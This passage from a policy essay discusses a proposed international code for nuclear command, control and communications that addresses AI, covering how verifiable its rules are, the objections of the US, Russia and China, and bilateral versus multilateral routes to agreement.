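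The best reply, from War on the Rocks, is that confidence-building measures were never meant to work like arms control. They can reduce misunderstandings without enforcement, and a state that departs from its usual behaviour may give others an early warning. The early warning is less reliable than the reduction in misunderstandings. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on such exchanges, but this came a year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

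How much verification a rule needs depends on what happens to a state that follows it while a rival does not:

| Rule | Position of a state whose rival ignores the rule | Could outsiders notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat fail-safe reviews | Still safer than before | No |
| Confirm an attack by a route without AI | Still safer than before | No |
| Announce missile launches | Its own tests cause less alarm | Usually |
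| Stay out of rivals' NC3 | Loses intelligence and a possible weapon | Sometimes |
| Keep missiles off alert | Could lose them in a surprise attack | Partly, by satellite |

A government has a reason to repeat fail-safe reviews even if it expects every rival to cheat, because its own false alerts could start a war that destroys it. A rule requiring these reviews can't be verified, but that is a weak argument against adopting it. It is a much stronger argument against rules on hacking and alert levels, because a state gains an advantage by breaking them. A code could also make states too confident that their rivals are complying. It could reduce this danger by requiring each state to assume in its fail-safe reviews that rivals are breaking all their promises.

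### Interests and objections

The United States generally favours more notice and fewer limits. It led the August 2026 call for launch notices, but its 2010 promise left room for tests that it would not announce through the Hague Code. Su and colleagues observe that in the debate over autonomous weapons, American officials largely avoid the word "control" and speak of machines carrying out their commanders' intentions. They can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows which uses of AI will be dangerous and which will prevent mistakes, so a limit written in 2026 might block a useful safeguard in 2028. That is a good reason to review the limits often, but a poor one for rejecting a limit on AI in launch orders, where speed gains little and an error could be fatal.

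Russia objects to undefined terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability", and the objection has some merit. A Russian general could not know whether a program met such a standard, and a rival could accuse Russia of breaking it at any time. Some observers suspect that Russia mainly wants to keep its options open, since it has also called talks on AI governance premature. Other governments could test this by proposing a rule without those terms, such as a ban on any program sending a launch order unless two people have each approved it on separate equipment. A Russian rejection would show that undefined terms were not the real obstacle.

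China says that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to reduce their much larger arsenals before China accepts limits or greater openness. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy that learned where the missiles were could hope to destroy them all. This is a serious objection to visits or detailed declarations of forces, but a weaker one to hotlines and launch notices, which do not reveal how many missiles a country has.

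China has proposed that the five recognised nuclear states promise never to use nuclear weapons first. ECFR reports that critics consider this unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Outsiders cannot verify such a promise, since a missile kept for retaliation could also strike first. American officials who accept unverified pledges of human control can't consistently reject China's proposal only because it is unverifiable, but they can also object because their allies rely on the possibility of American first use. China could reply that a state with no plans to strike first gives its rivals less reason to keep their missiles on alert.

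The four nuclear-armed states outside the five-power group face different obstacles. India already subscribes to the Hague Code, and India and Pakistan exchange launch notices, so both could probably accept a limited code that treated them as equals. Israel would find it hard to sign a code addressed to nuclear-armed states without acknowledging that it is one. A code open to any country with long-range missiles or missile-warning radars would avoid this problem, but Israel has not subscribed to the Hague Code, which was also open to it. North Korea had fired more than 25 ballistic missiles in 2026 by late May, in breach of Security Council resolutions. Other governments would welcome advance notice of its launches but would not want to imply that they were lawful.

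Disarmament advocates similarly object that rules for handling nuclear weapons safely may make the weapons seem acceptable. The Hague Code partly addresses this with a clause stating that carrying out its transparency measures does not justify the missile programmes they cover. An NC3 code could include a similar clause about nuclear arsenals. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network argues that practical measures can reduce nuclear risk while wider negotiations remain blocked, and need not replace disarmament.

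Advocates of disarmament have grounds to suspect that a code would help legitimise nuclear weapons. The Hague Code urges subscribers to show restraint and, where possible, to reduce their missile holdings, yet its nuclear-armed members have continued to modernise theirs. Nothing suggests that the Code caused this, but it did not prevent it. Governments may also find it politically easier to keep a safer arsenal. However, an accidental launch would kill people whether or not governments had declared the weapons legitimate, and disarmament would take many years even if negotiations began tomorrow.

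### Routes to a code in 2026

Governments would be starting from a low point in nuclear arms control. No binding limits remain on American and Russian strategic forces, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in May 2026 without consensus, as the previous two had. In October a UN committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that mentioned the failure and called on nuclear states to meet their disarmament obligations. Jiji Press (2026) reports that 150 states voted in favour, seven voted against, including China, Russia and North Korea, and 25 abstained, including the United States and France. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons while the risk of miscalculation grows.

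The conditions that make agreement harder also make accidents more dangerous. But a code would not need the approval of an NPT conference, where a single objection can block the final document. It could also include India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the treaty.

Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), and each pair could in principle mistake the other's actions for an attack. The possible routes differ in how many pairs they cover:

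| Route | Pairs covered | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | 1 | Would fill the largest gap in existing agreements | A dispute over Taiwan could stop it |
| Add Russia | 3 | Covers the three largest arsenals | China wants the other two to reduce theirs first |
| All five recognised nuclear states | 10 | Already have a forum | Leaves out South Asia |
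| Open code | Up to 36 | Any state can join | The states that matter most may stay away |

These counts exaggerate the value of the broader routes because they include pairs such as Britain and France, which are unlikely to attack each other. India and Pakistan are only one pair, but they have fought recently and would have very little time to check a warning. They could adopt an accident notice and regular hotline tests whatever the larger powers decide.

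Gryazin recommends starting with national fail-safe reviews and bilateral crisis procedures. The five recognised nuclear states could then agree on an agenda covering human control, incident messages and the treatment of AI-generated warnings. Su and colleagues likewise think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic for now, and would use existing meetings to develop ideas before taking them to the five nuclear states or to a UN body. Starting bilaterally lets two governments settle a narrow text without first agreeing about Ukraine, Iran and North Korea.

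The Shenzhen declaration gives the three-power route new political support. ECFR thinks that Britain and France could join measures such as launch notices without giving up much, and that their joining might help persuade China. Russia has previously wanted them included in any multilateral arms control talks, but Britain and France have resisted because their arsenals are small. European governments also fear that Washington might make concessions over Ukraine to secure an agreement with Moscow.

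An open code would give countries without nuclear weapons a voice. Some of them have a direct role in NC3, since they host American radars or operate aircraft that could carry American bombs. But a code that 150 countries had signed could look successful even if China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had all refused to sign. To prevent this, the code's founders could require a minimum number of nuclear-armed members before it took effect. They could also let members admit new states and change technical rules by a large majority, because under the Hague Code's consensus rule any subscriber can block an improvement.

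Governments could start with bilateral agreements and still adopt a wider code later if they use the same forms from the beginning. If the United States and China agreed on a one-page incident notice, and India and Pakistan adopted the same page, a later code could join the two arrangements without renegotiating either. Officers who had used the notice for several years could tell the negotiators which fields had caused confusion.
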